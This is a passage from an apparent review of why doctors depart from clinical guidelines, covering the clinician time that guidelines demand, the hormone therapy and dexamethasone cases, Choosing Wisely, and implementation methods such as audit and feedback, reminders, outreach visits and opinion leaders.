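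### More recommended care than working hours

Doctors often say they leave out recommended care because they lack time. Several teams have examined this by adding up how long all the recommended care would take. *Guidelines should consider clinicians’ time needed to treat* (Johansson, Guyatt and Montori, 2023) cites a 2003 estimate by Yarnall and colleagues that a doctor would need 7.4 hours of every working day just to carry out the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force. This would leave very little time for patients who were ill.

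Yarnall, Østbye and colleagues (2009), in *Family Physicians as Team Leaders*, added care for chronic diseases and acute complaints and reached 21.7 hours a day for a standard list of 2,500 patients. In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (2022), Porter and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2020 guidelines and simulated lists of 2,500 adults representative of the American population. Their total was 26.7 hours a day, according to HealthDay's *Not Enough Time in a Day for Recommended Primary Care* (2022). They estimated that the doctor would need 9.3 hours if nurses, dietitians, counselors and others shared the work, according to UChicago Medicine's *Primary care doctors would need more than 24 hours/day*.

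| Hours a day for 2,500 patients | Doctor alone | Doctor in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Chronic disease care | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute care | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Documentation and messages | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 9.3 |

The results of these simulations depend on how many minutes the researchers allowed for each task. I.M. Matters' *Not enough time for primary care clinicians to provide guideline-recommended care* (2022) notes that Porter and colleagues found little evidence on the time each chronic disease takes at each visit. But the main conclusion would hold even if the estimates were well off. Even with 1,500 patients the total was 16 hours a day, so the estimates would have to be twice the true times for the work to fit into eight hours.

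The simulations show that a doctor working alone can't follow every guideline. They don't show which recommendations she will drop, or that lack of time explains any particular omission. An eight-hour day covers 30% of the 26.7 hours needed to follow every recommendation, but she could follow more than 30% of them by choosing those that take less time. Prescribing a statin may take a minute, while counseling a patient about diet may take 15.

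*Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence* found a similar pattern in actual practice among Dutch general practitioners. It compared recommendations that take more and less of a doctor's time, and the time required was strongly correlated with adherence. The great majority of the variation in adherence was between recommendations rather than between doctors. In the Netherlands, at least, what a recommendation requires is a better predictor of whether patients will get the care than which doctor they see.

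Time is one of the few proposed obstacles that researchers have compared with measured adherence. The comparison doesn't prove that lack of time is the cause, because the recommendations that take longest often involve counseling, which doctors may skip because they doubt that it works.

*Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care* reports that only 8% of American adults get every preventive service that guidelines recommend for them. This low rate is compatible with fairly good delivery of each service. If 20 services apply to someone, and each independently has an 88% chance of being delivered, the chance of receiving all 20 is about 8%.

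### Time needed to treat

Johansson and colleagues want guideline panels to estimate the clinician time that a recommendation would take before they issue it. They call this measure the time needed to treat. It has three forms, which *Health dialogue intervention versus opportunistic screening in primary care*, the protocol for a prevention trial, sets out. If t is the clinician's time per eligible person, N the number of eligible people, B the number of additional people who benefit, and T the clinician's total time with patients in a year, then:

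time to improve the outcome for one person = t × N / B

absolute time needed to treat = t × N

relative time needed to treat = t × N / T

The main worked example is a recommendation from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) that general practitioners identify inactive adults and briefly advise them to exercise. According to Blinkhorn (2024), in *TNT to Improve Primary Care Practice*, Johansson and colleagues assumed a list of 2,000 adults and 1 to 11 minutes for the questionnaire and any advice. Lin reports in *TNT* that following the recommendation would take each doctor 167 hours a year, or 15% of all face-to-face time with patients. It would take 3 hours for each additional person who reported more physical activity.

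Spread over 2,000 adults, 167 hours is an average of 5 minutes each. If that is 15% of the doctor's face-to-face time, the doctor spends about 1,110 hours a year with patients. At 3 hours per success, 167 hours would produce about 56 people who say they exercise more, or just under 3% of the list. The doctor could have used the same time for nearly 670 appointments of 15 minutes.

Lin considers this clearly excessive, but the time needed to treat counts only hours and people, not how much each person gains. Three hours each might be time well spent if the 56 people kept exercising for years, but almost any other use of the time would be better if they exercised slightly more for a few months or only said they did. The measure is most useful for comparing recommendations with similar benefits. Blinkhorn describes a Canadian analysis of screening to prevent fractures, in which assessing each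 woman's risk first would take 58 clinician hours over 25 years, compared with 112 hours for routine bone density scans, a saving of about two hours a year.

The inputs can also be weak. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *How was this calculation made?* reports that the times in the fracture analysis came from a convenience survey that the Task Force distributed by email and social media. Clinicians who answer such a survey may be the ones who feel most pressed for time.

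Each recommendation may look manageable to the panel that writes it, because no panel is responsible for the total time that all the recommendations take. In *Prioritizing Patients With the Greatest Care Needs* (2025), Niklasson, Montori and Johansson report that NICE recommends 379 lifestyle interventions, and that almost 100 of them apply to more than a quarter of the population. Only 3% of the 379 have high- or moderate-certainty evidence that they help people change their behavior. Following all of them would take more doctors than the United Kingdom has and five times as many nurses. A doctor who agrees that exercise is good for people but never raises the subject may have reasonably decided that her time does more good elsewhere.

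### Payment, missing services and patients who refuse

Sharing the work with other staff would relieve much of the pressure on doctors' time, but someone has to pay those staff. Porter and colleagues calculated that other members of a team could handle 65% of primary care services. UChicago News points out that in the United States, payment for many counseling services depends on the patient having a qualifying disease. A clinic that hires a dietitian to advise people before they develop diabetes may therefore be unable to bill for the advice. *The Role of eHealth in Optimizing Preventive Care* likewise lists reimbursement among the barriers to preventive care, along with lack of time and skills and low patient motivation. Such lists rest largely on clinicians' reports, so they show that payment is a common complaint but don't measure how much care patients miss because of it.

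Administrative records are better evidence that services are sometimes missing and that patients sometimes refuse. British general practices are paid for meeting quality targets, and they can exclude a patient from the calculation by recording an accepted reason. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* lists the reasons used in Scotland. One is that a test or specialist service is unavailable. Another, "informed dissent", covers patients who don't agree to an investigation or treatment and patients who refuse to attend a review after at least three invitations in a year.

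Giving doctors more information won't make an unavailable service available. It might reduce refusals if it helps doctors explain the treatment better, but patients who understand a treatment are still entitled to decline it. A measure of adherence that ignores refusals counts it as a failure when a doctor respects a patient's decision.

### When departing from the guideline is correct

Clinicians are sometimes right not to follow a guideline, although all these explanations treat non-adherence as a problem to solve. A patient may be allergic to the recommended drug, already taking the highest dose they can tolerate, or too close to death to benefit. The 2026 review of cholesterol treatment accepts that such reasons sometimes justify not intensifying it, but attributes a large proportion of missed opportunities to correctable inertia. In *A pilot qualitative study to explore stakeholder opinions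 regarding prescribing quality indicators*, a Dutch diabetes specialist complained that outside bodies saw 80% of patients on metformin, a standard diabetes drug, as a poor score and expected 100%.

How much non-adherence is justified depends on who judges it. Persell and colleagues (2010) examined the medical reasons American doctors recorded for exceptions to quality measures and found most of them appropriate. This is evidence that doctors who record a reason usually have a good one. The finding doesn't cover patients for whom the doctor recorded no reason, and doctors rarely record clinical inertia.

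British figures suggest that recorded exceptions are too few to account for large gaps in treatment. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* gives a median exception rate of under 6% after the first year of the payment scheme. If 60% of patients got a treatment and doctors recorded valid exceptions for 6%, the other 34% would be unexplained. Some of these patients might have had good reasons that nobody recorded, but practices could improve their scores by recording exceptions, so the 6% may include some doubtful ones.

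Justified exceptions also change how to read the results of guideline trials. Suppose 15% of patients should not have a drug that 50% now take. The highest appropriate rate is then 85%, and the shortfall is 35 percentage points instead of 50. A mailing that raised use by 4 points would close 11% of that shortfall, not 8%, provided the extra prescriptions went to the right patients. If some went to patients in the other 15%, the measured improvement would include inappropriate prescriptions.

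Lists of exceptions work least well for patients with several diseases. A list can note that an allergy rules out one drug, but a patient with diabetes, heart disease, lung disease and kidney disease may have no recorded reason to refuse any single recommendation and still be unable to manage all of them. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, from a working group of the Guidelines International Network, argues that doctors should use their time with these patients to decide together what matters most, rather than work through each guideline in turn.

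Niklasson and colleagues describe a 74-year-old woman with prediabetes, high cholesterol and knee pain who is grieving and sleeping badly after her son's suicide. Her doctor could use the visit to increase her cholesterol treatment, review her alcohol questionnaire and advise her to exercise more. If the doctor talks with her about her son instead, an audit of the records could show three missed recommendations.

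## When publication alone did change practice

A few publications have changed practice within weeks despite these obstacles. The best-known cases are a 2002 report that hormone therapy after menopause did more harm than good, and a 2020 announcement that a cheap steroid saves lives in severe COVID-19. Both changes were many times larger than the 0 to 4 points that a mailed guideline typically achieves. But press coverage, official alerts and patients' own decisions were also at work, so neither case shows the effect of publication alone.

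### Hormone therapy after July 2002

In the 1990s, American doctors increasingly prescribed hormone therapy to women after menopause, believing it had wide health benefits. The Women's Health Initiative tested that belief in a large randomized trial. In July 2002, its researchers reported that women taking estrogen combined with progestin had more heart attacks, strokes, blood clots and breast cancers than women taking a placebo. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early.

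Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy*, tracked hormone therapy prescriptions filled at American pharmacies. Annual prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, then held steady until June 2002. Between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the combined pill that the trial had tested, fell by 66%. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains estrogen alone, fell by 33%, although the July report was about the combined pill. Hersh and colleagues projected 57 million prescriptions for 2003, 37% below the earlier plateau.

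The trend was flat for more than two years before the report, so an existing decline is unlikely to explain the fall. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites records from Medco, a company that manages drug benefits, in which the monthly prescription rate dropped from 12.5% to 9.4% within three months. Many women would have stopped treatment anyway, since 53% of users did so in 2001, but the share rose to 67% in 2002. Prescribing also fell in Australia, Britain, Spain and Canada, according to *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea*.

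An earlier trial of the same treatment had much less effect. In 1998, researchers reported from the HERS trial that combined hormones did not protect women with heart disease from further heart attacks. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* reports that among white women aged 50 and over in Marin County, California, use of combined therapy fell by 14% between 1998 and 2001, and by 57.3% between 2002 and a survey in 2006 and 2007. Stopping the pills was equally easy both times. But the later trial enrolled mostly healthy women, who made up most of the treatment's users. It also found harm, not just a lack of benefit, and got far more press coverage. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

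Press coverage was especially important because a woman who saw the news could stop taking her pills without asking anyone. Pharmacy records don't show whether the patient stopped taking the pills or the doctor stopped prescribing them, so they don't measure how doctors responded to reading the report. The US Food and Drug Administration also required a prominent new label warning in January 2003. That may have contributed to the fall in the first half of 2003, but not to the drop in the first three months after the report. Doctors may have feared lawsuits from patients who had a heart attack or breast cancer while taking hormones, but prescription counts can't show how much that fear mattered.

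The response also went further than the evidence justified. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes that participants in the trial were 63.2 years old on average and that most were more than ten years past menopause. Most American women taking hormones were younger. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) found that use fell from 26.9% in 1999 to 4.7% by early 2020, with the greatest decline among women aged 52 to 64. Later research suggested that the treatment carried no additional risk for younger women within ten years of menopause, but prescribing did not recover, according to the *Brazilian Guideline on Menopausal Cardiovascular Health* (2024).

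### Dexamethasone after June 2020

On June 16, 2020, the researchers running RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen. Among all patients compared, deaths within 28 days fell by 2.8 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 36 people treated. Patients receiving more breathing support benefited more, while those who did not need oxygen may have been harmed.

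*Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of patients in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of patients on oxygen received a steroid. By January 2021, 75% to 80% did. An interrupted time series analysis estimated an immediate jump of 20 percentage points, from 29% to 49%, and use kept rising until October. The jump alone was five times the median effect of printed materials in Cochrane's current review.

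Patients who were not on oxygen are a rough control group. About 15% of them received steroids, and that rate did not change after the announcement. If doctors had become more willing to prescribe steroids in general, that rate should have risen too. The records don't include the reason for each prescription, so the totals count some patients taking steroids for other conditions such as asthma. These prescriptions inflate the level of use but are unlikely to explain a sudden jump.

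In this case, doctors lacked the information. *The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee* recounts that early in the pandemic, an American hospital system's expert committee advised against routine steroids because studies of influenza and earlier coronaviruses suggested they could do harm. Practice there changed dramatically once the RECOVERY results came out.

Many other factors also helped the British announcement change practice. On the same day, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, alerted hospitals about using dexamethasone and managing its supply, and national guidance recommended steroids for patients on oxygen. Närhi and colleagues suggest that wide media coverage may have made the treatment more acceptable to patients. Between 20% and 25% of hospital patients with COVID-19 were dying at the time, and doctors had no other treatment proven to prevent deaths. Dexamethasone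 was cheap and already in stock, and doctors in most specialties had used steroids before. British hospitals had recruited the patients for the trial, so many of their doctors already knew what it was testing.

Even with these advantages, adoption was uneven. Among patients with moderate or severe disease, 87.5% of those under 50 received a steroid, compared with 70.3% of those aged 80 or over. Only 54.2% of pregnant women received one, compared with 87.8% of other women of similar age. Some doctors may have had good reasons to hold back, such as the risk of confusion in frail patients. But official advice on steroids in pregnancy was limited and kept changing, which may explain part of the difference. The general guidance also changed. NICE recommended steroids only for severe or critical disease in September 2020, then extended the advice to everyone on oxygen in April 2021, citing "the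 need for clear and unambiguous terminology".

### Blood pressure drugs after ALLHAT

Large trials with important results don't always produce such a response. ALLHAT, an American trial of blood pressure drugs, enrolled more than 40,000 patients. In December 2002, its researchers reported that thiazides worked at least as well as newer, more expensive drugs. The following year, a national guideline recommended thiazides as the usual first treatment.

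Doctors did start prescribing more thiazides. Among newly treated American patients without complicating conditions, prescription records show that the share who started on a thiazide rose from 33% in 2001–2002 to 43% in 2003–2004, and was 41% the year after. A 10-point rise would be an excellent result for a mailed guideline, but this one followed both a major trial and a national guideline, and there was no comparison group. More than half of these patients still started on a different drug.

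Further progress was slow. The trial's sponsors later started a project that sent trained advisers to talk to doctors about the findings. Thiazide prescriptions rose by only 3.9% in counties where the project was not active, compared with 8.7% where it was most active, according to I.M. Matters (2010). The researchers said the project had to compete with drug companies and others who publicly questioned the findings. The companies selling the newer drugs also had the money to keep repeating their message to doctors.

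ALLHAT also found harm. In 2000, the researchers stopped testing the drug doxazosin because it was riskier than a thiazide-type drug and no more effective. Doctors could have switched patients to any of several alternatives, but EmpowHER, a consumer health website, reports that researchers saw only modest declines in doxazosin's use. If this brief account is right, evidence of harm and an easy alternative are not always enough to change practice substantially.

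### The first Choosing Wisely lists

Choosing Wisely began in 2012, when the American Board of Internal Medicine Foundation asked medical specialty societies to list common tests and treatments that patients often don't need. *Early Trends Among Seven Recommendations From the Choosing Wisely Campaign* (Rosenberg et al., 2015) used insurance claims to follow seven of these services through September 2013, about a year and a half after the first lists appeared. *Choosing Wisely Campaign Only Modestly Reduces Unnecessary Services* (Syrop, 2015) reports that two became significantly less common, three did not change significantly and two became more common. The percentages below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *Physicians Aren't Choosing Wisely*.

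| Service that the lists discouraged | Share of patients who received it |
|---|---|
| Scans for uncomplicated headache | 14.9% before, 13.4% after |
| Heart scans without a history of heart disease | 10.8% before, 9.7% after |
| Antibiotics for acute sinusitis | 84.5% before, 83.7% after (not significant) |
| Chest X-rays before surgery in patients with normal findings | 91.2%, no significant change |
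| Scans for low back pain without warning signs | 53.7%, no significant change |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs despite high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease | 14.4% before, 16.2% after |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) tests in women under 30 | 4.8% before, 6.0% after |

The largest improvement was 1.5 percentage points. The three most common services, which offered the most room for improvement, hardly changed at all.

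The study had no control group, so both the two small declines and the increases may have had other causes. HPV tests were becoming more widely available during these years, and the lists could have slowed a rise that would otherwise have been steeper. Claims data also leave out much of what the doctor knew, so some of these services were probably appropriate. Rosenberg and his colleagues worked for the insurer Anthem, which would save money if doctors followed the lists. This conflict of interest gave them no obvious reason to find that the campaign had failed.

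In *Choosing Wisely*, a commentary for Science-Based Medicine, the cancer surgeon David Gorski gives several reasons for the poor result. American hospitals and clinics usually earn money from each test, so following the advice can reduce their income. The evidence behind some recommendations was also weak. Gorski quotes an editorial by Howard and Gross, who wrote that specialty societies had listed many services because no trial had tested them, and that doctors are more likely to abandon a treatment when a trial has shown that it doesn't work. He also cites a study by Simos and colleagues, which found no reduction in advanced scans for early breast cancer after a recommendation against them was published.

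Lack of publicity is a less convincing explanation, because Choosing Wisely was a national campaign and consumer groups helped spread its message to patients. But patients may still want a scan after hearing that it is often unnecessary, whereas a woman who hears that her pills may cause breast cancer has an obvious reason to stop taking them.

### Drug safety warnings

The FDA warns about drugs already on the market through safety alerts, letters to doctors and prominent notices on labels. These warnings are a better test of published messages than one or two famous cases because researchers have studied many of them, including some that failed. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi, Dorsey et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies published between 1990 and 2010 (reported in Gaffney, 2012, *Study*).

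Some warnings had large, immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012) quotes the review's description of the overall impact as "varied and unpredictable". Warnings about a specific drug produced particularly large drops in use. Whether those drops helped patients depended on what they took instead, and how much doctors substituted related drugs varied from case to case.

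Some warnings also affected patients who were not at risk. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes large declines among patients at risk and modest declines among those who were not. Similarly, younger women gave up hormone therapy, although the trial had tested it mainly in older women.

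According to American Medical News (2012), the review found that the FDA's risk warnings worked best when they were clear and repeated consistently over time. Caleb Alexander, who directed the study, suggested that the agency copy drug companies by identifying the doctors who prescribe a drug most and contacting them directly. The review compared warnings about different drugs, so the clearest and most repeated ones may also have concerned the most serious risks.

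Ordinary guidelines will probably do worse than these warnings. An FDA warning carries official authority, and a doctor who ignores one may find a malpractice claim harder to defend. Researchers are also more likely to study warnings that attracted attention. If many of those warnings still failed, publishing a guideline on a less urgent subject is unlikely to achieve much.

### Which recommendations Dutch doctors followed

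Comparing recommendations with one another avoids relying on a few dramatic events. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) covers 47 recommendations from ten guidelines issued by the Dutch College of General Practitioners. Over three months, 61 general practitioners recorded what they did whenever one of the guidelines applied. They followed the recommendations in 61% of 12,880 relevant decisions.

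Four general practitioners judged whether each recommendation had certain attributes, such as being vague or requiring new skills. The researchers then compared adherence to recommendations with and without each of 12 attributes, and found that all 12 were related to adherence. The figures for four of them are below.

| Attribute of the recommendation | Followed when present | Followed when absent |
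|---|---|---|
| Controversial or at odds with doctors' values | 35% | 68% |
| Vague and not specific | 36% | 67% |
| Requires a change in established routines | 44% | 67% |
| Supported by scientific evidence | 71% | 57% |

Controversy, vagueness and the need to break a habit were the strongest predictors of adherence. Their effects were mainly independent, and together they explained only 17% of the variation. Adherence was 14 points higher for recommendations backed by evidence, less than half the difference associated with clear wording.

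Vagueness is the only one of the three that is purely a wording problem. A guideline panel can replace "consider treatment where appropriate" with a drug, a dose and a threshold, but it can't stop a recommendation from being controversial without changing what it recommends. If doctors had followed the vague recommendations as often as the clear ones, they would have followed the guidelines in about 700 more of the 12,880 decisions, raising overall adherence by about 5 percentage points. That is probably the most that better wording could have achieved in this group, because it assumes that vagueness caused the whole difference.

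The study can't establish that vague wording caused doctors to ignore recommendations. Panels may write vaguely when the evidence is unclear or their members disagree, and doctors may then ignore the advice for the same reasons. The 12,880 decisions also concerned only 47 recommendations, so a few unpopular ones could account for much of a difference between categories. The assessors' initial agreement on the attributes was only moderate. The doctors were volunteers who recorded their own behavior, although when four of them were checked, their records mostly matched an independent observer's.

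High adherence also doesn't mean that publication changed anything. Grol and colleagues acknowledge that some recommendations probably described what doctors were already prepared to do. When recommendations required doctors to change their practice, doctors followed them less than half the time.

### Conditions that favor a published message

The hormone therapy report and the dexamethasone announcement had several features that most guidelines lack. They concerned serious harm or a large reduction in deaths. Doctors had to do only one simple thing, stop a pill or prescribe a familiar drug, and it took little time or money. Wide publicity reached patients as well as doctors. The Choosing Wisely lists also had publicity, but they covered dozens of different services, often without clear evidence of harm, and following them could cost hospitals income. ALLHAT's recommendation on thiazides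 was simple and cheap to follow, but it concerned a choice between drugs that all worked, and companies with competing products disputed it.

These conditions come from selected cases, and nobody has tested whether they hold generally. The cases are well known because their outcomes were striking, and it is easy to find features that fit a known outcome. The features also tend to occur together, since news of serious harm attracts publicity, so a handful of cases can't show which ones matter. Doxazosin seems to have met at least three of the four conditions, yet its use declined only modestly.

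Novelty may be a fifth condition. Both successful publications contradicted what many doctors believed, while the failed Ontario mailings repeated recommendations that most of the surveyed doctors already accepted. This would also explain why the information-deficit assumption holds in some cases and fails in others. But HERS and the doxazosin result were also new information, and they had much smaller effects.

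Researchers could test this fairly by rating new guidelines and trial reports on these conditions at publication, before anyone knows whether practice will change, and then measuring the change. Most guidelines would probably get low ratings. Those in the Dutch study each contained 20 to 50 recommendations, too many for a doctor to carry out with one simple act.

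## What feedback, reminders, visits and payment add

Few guidelines meet the conditions that made the hormone and steroid announcements so effective, so organizations that want a guideline followed usually add another intervention. Different interventions address different obstacles. Feedback can show doctors that they provide less recommended care than they think, a reminder can prompt them to order a test they forgot, and payment can cover the time a task takes. In reviews, the average gain from most of these interventions is between about 3 and 11 percentage points.

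### Audit and feedback

Audit and feedback mainly addresses doctors' tendency to overestimate their own adherence. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) explains the method with control theory, in which people compare their performance with a target, notice a gap, act to close it and check again. The method therefore depends on measuring care accurately and quickly, and on doctors wanting to close the gap. Doctors who get poor results often respond that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate, or that they don't know how to do better. The first two objections are sometimes correct, because administrative records can leave out what made a patient unusual.

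Cochrane's review, first published in 2025 and reissued in 2026, covers 292 randomized trials found by a search up to June 2020. The median gain over no feedback was 2.7 points, and the weighted mean was 6.2 (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median is lower because many trials found little gain, while large gains in some others raised the mean.

The median has fallen with each edition whose figures appear here. It was 7 points in the 2003 edition, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, and 4.3 in the 2012 edition. That doesn't prove that feedback has become less effective, because each edition covers a different mix of doctors and tasks, and Ivers and Foy report that the effects in trials have, if anything, grown slightly over the past decade.

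The Cochrane reviewers also looked for features that distinguish the more successful trials, after allowing for how much recommended care patients were already getting and how many other strategies accompanied the feedback. Effects were larger when:

- doctors saw their own data, not their team's;
- the feedback compared them with top performers or a benchmark;
- a local champion whom they already knew was involved;
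- the feedback included discussion, not just a document or lecture;
- someone helped them engage with the results, and they had an action plan.

Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers had no significant effect, possibly because doctors already near or above average see no need to change.

Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, although control theory predicts the opposite. The reviewers were comparing different trials, and researchers may have used repeated feedback where they expected change to be difficult. Similar differences between trials could also explain why some other features were associated with larger effects. Trials that randomized doctors to different versions of feedback give firmer evidence, but on fewer points. Their results favor including a comparison with peers and helping doctors identify the most important problems and act on them.

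Feedback can also do harm. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which endoscopists gamed their figures to appear to meet targets. Doctors may also neglect care that nobody measures, and few feedback programs check for this.

### Three letters to heavy prescribers

A letter comparing a doctor's prescribing with that of other doctors is one of the cheapest forms of feedback. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older and disabled people, tested such a letter for Schedule II drugs, a tightly controlled group that includes opioid painkillers and stimulants. *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

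Medicare identified 1,525 doctors and other practitioners who had prescribed far more of these drugs than others in the same state and specialty in at least two of the three years from 2011 to 2013. On average, they accounted for 406% more filled prescriptions than their peers. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive a letter in September 2014 and the other half to receive nothing. Seven had died before Medicare drew up the list, leaving 1,518.

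Over the next 90 days, prescribers in the control group averaged 461 filled prescriptions each, counted in 30-day supplies. The estimated average in the letter group was 3.5 higher, with a confidence interval from 6.4 lower to 13.4 higher, which excludes a reduction of more than 1.4%. Undelivered mail can't explain the lack of a reduction. The post office returned 131 of the 760 letters, and Medicare sent them again to new addresses. Even if none of the 131 had arrived, the letter could have cut prescribing by no more than about 1.7% among those who received it.

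The letter had two features that Cochrane links to larger effects: it gave prescribers their own data, and they had plenty of room to change. But it had no local champion or discussion, and it compared prescribers with their peers in general, not with the best performers. Some recipients may also have been prescribing this way deliberately, since 21% had already been investigated for fraud or abuse. That is at most part of the explanation, because the researchers found no effect on the other recipients either.

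For its next letters, about the antipsychotic quetiapine, the team used more recent prescribing data and better addresses, wrote to prescribers several times and put more emphasis on the harm of inappropriate prescribing. In a trial published in JAMA Psychiatry in 2018, Sacarny and other colleagues randomized 5,055 primary care clinicians who prescribed a lot of quetiapine to receive either three letters about their prescribing or an unrelated letter about Medicare rules. Over nine months, the first group prescribed 11.1% fewer days of quetiapine than the second.

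The quetiapine letters also told recipients that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing, so they combined feedback with an implied threat. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from each. Quetiapine use fell most among patients whose diagnoses did not justify it, but it also fell among patients for whom guidelines support the drug, so not all of the reduction was an improvement.

In a trial published in the Lancet in 2016, Hallsworth and colleagues randomized 1,581 general practices in England whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. England's chief medical officer sent doctors in half of these practices a letter telling them that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics per head than theirs. Over six months, these practices issued 127 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 patients, compared with 131 in the control group. This 3.3% reduction was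 small for each practice, but it came to about 73,000 fewer prescriptions in total, and the letter cost very little.

The successful letters differed from the unsuccessful one in the drug, the recipients, and other ways such as who signed them or how often they were sent, so comparing the three trials can't show why only some worked. The English letter shows only that a single mailing is sometimes enough.

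Covering too many topics may weaken feedback, but the evidence is thin, and Cochrane found no significant relationship between the number of measures in an audit and its effect. *General practitioners' awareness of their own drug prescribing profiles* reports that mailed feedback on 13 groups of drugs did not change how much doctors prescribed, even though local general practitioners had started the project themselves. After visits from advisers, most practices became better at estimating their own prescribing, so doctors can evidently learn how much they prescribe without prescribing any less.

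### Reminders during the visit

Feedback usually summarizes months of care, and doctors read it when the patients are not there. A reminder appears during the consultation, for example when a patient with diabetes is due for an eye examination. Reminders help when doctors would otherwise forget a recommendation or fail to notice that it applies to the patient. Computerized decision support can also use the patient's record to recommend a particular drug or test.

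Reminders did best in the older literature. *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?* (Grimshaw and Eccles, 2004) reports a median gain of 14.1 points across 14 cluster randomized trials, with results ranging from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 34. More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least for computerized systems. Kwan and colleagues (BMJ, 2020) combined 108 studies of decision support, covering more than a million patients, and found an average gain of 5.8 points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

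Specific prompts may work better than general decision support. The 2015 overview *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* covers 18 reviews of reminders, 14 of which found improvements in care. Three of the four that found no clear benefit dealt with general decision support systems. The evidence that reminders improve patients' health is weaker, as only four of the 11 reviews that reported patient outcomes found a benefit.

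A reminder won't help much if the doctor has already noticed the problem and decided not to act, as many did in the telemonitoring study of high blood pressure. A conversation may help such doctors more than another alert would.

### Meetings and personal visits

Educational meetings address gaps in knowledge and skill. Forsetlund and colleagues' 2021 update of the Cochrane review found that meetings and workshops increased compliance with recommended practice by about 7 percentage points compared with no intervention. Active participation seems to help. *The effectiveness of clinical guideline implementation strategies* (2008), an overview of 33 reviews, classed interactive education as effective and lectures as ineffective. But these labels don't show the size of the effects, and doctors who attend interactive workshops may be more motivated than those who attend lectures.

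In an educational outreach visit, a trained person, often a doctor or pharmacist, meets clinicians where they work. Soumerai and Avorn developed the method in the early 1980s as "academic detailing", according to Luetsch et al. (2024). The visitor typically asks what the doctor does now, presents a few messages, answers objections and encourages the doctor to commit to a change. Unlike a leaflet, a visit can therefore address a doctor's particular disagreement or doubt.

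Cochrane's 2007 review *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* covers 69 studies with more than 15,000 health professionals. The median improvement was 5.6 percentage points (interquartile range 3 to 9). Effects on prescribing were fairly consistent, with a median of 4.8 points (interquartile range 3.0 to 6.5). Effects on other kinds of practice varied much more, and the reviewers could not explain why. Many of the visits were combined with other interventions, so the visits alone may have achieved less.

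Like the Ontario newsletter, visits have also been used to spread clinical trial results. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results*, a review of such efforts, reports that prescribing improved in three of the four outreach studies that measured it. In the fourth, doctors in both groups began prescribing more ACE inhibitors, and the visits made no additional difference.

Staffing and doctors' willingness to receive visitors limit the number of visits. In *Is untargeted educational outreach visiting delivered by pharmaceutical advisers effective* (Eccles, Steen and colleagues, 2007), a trial on choosing antidepressants, most of the English general practices accepted only one of the two visits they were offered. A visiting program needs trained advisers and months of appointments, whereas a letter can reach every doctor in a country in a week.

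### Respected colleagues and the cesarean guideline

Doctors rely heavily on one another for advice, so some programs recruit the colleagues they already listen to. In *Local opinion leaders*, Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) define opinion leaders as people whom others see as credible and trustworthy, and who spread good practice through methods such as informal teaching. A respected colleague can change what doctors think their peers expect and explain how a guideline applies to patients in their own hospital. Flodgren and colleagues found a median gain of 10.8 points, with the middle half of results between 3.5 and 14.6, though some of the programs combined opinion leaders with other strategies.

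The best-known trial tested the use of opinion leaders to promote the Canadian cesarean guideline, which encouraged vaginal birth for suitable women who had previously had a cesarean. Publishing the guideline had barely changed recorded practice. Lomas and colleagues (JAMA, 1991) assigned 16 community hospitals, with 76 doctors, to audit and feedback, education by a local opinion leader, or a control group, and then checked the charts of 3,552 women.

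After two years, women whose doctors had been taught by an opinion leader were 46% more likely than women in the control group to attempt labor and 85% more likely to give birth vaginally. In the hospitals that received feedback, neither rate differed from the control group's. The researchers found no harm that they could attribute to either program.

Both increases are relative, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage-point gains from other methods. With 16 hospitals divided among three groups, a few unusually persuasive leaders could also have produced much of the difference. Still, all the groups had the same guideline, so the trial is better evidence that colleagues can succeed where feedback fails than a comparison between two reviews. It can't show how often this happens. Finding influential doctors nationally is also harder than mailing a letter, and a colleague who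 is influential on childbirth may have no influence on diabetes.

### Matching the lever to the obstacle

If each method works on particular obstacles, organizations should do better by tailoring, which means finding out what the obstacles are before choosing a method. A team might interview doctors, learn that they agree with a guideline but forget it, and set up reminders instead of holding a workshop.

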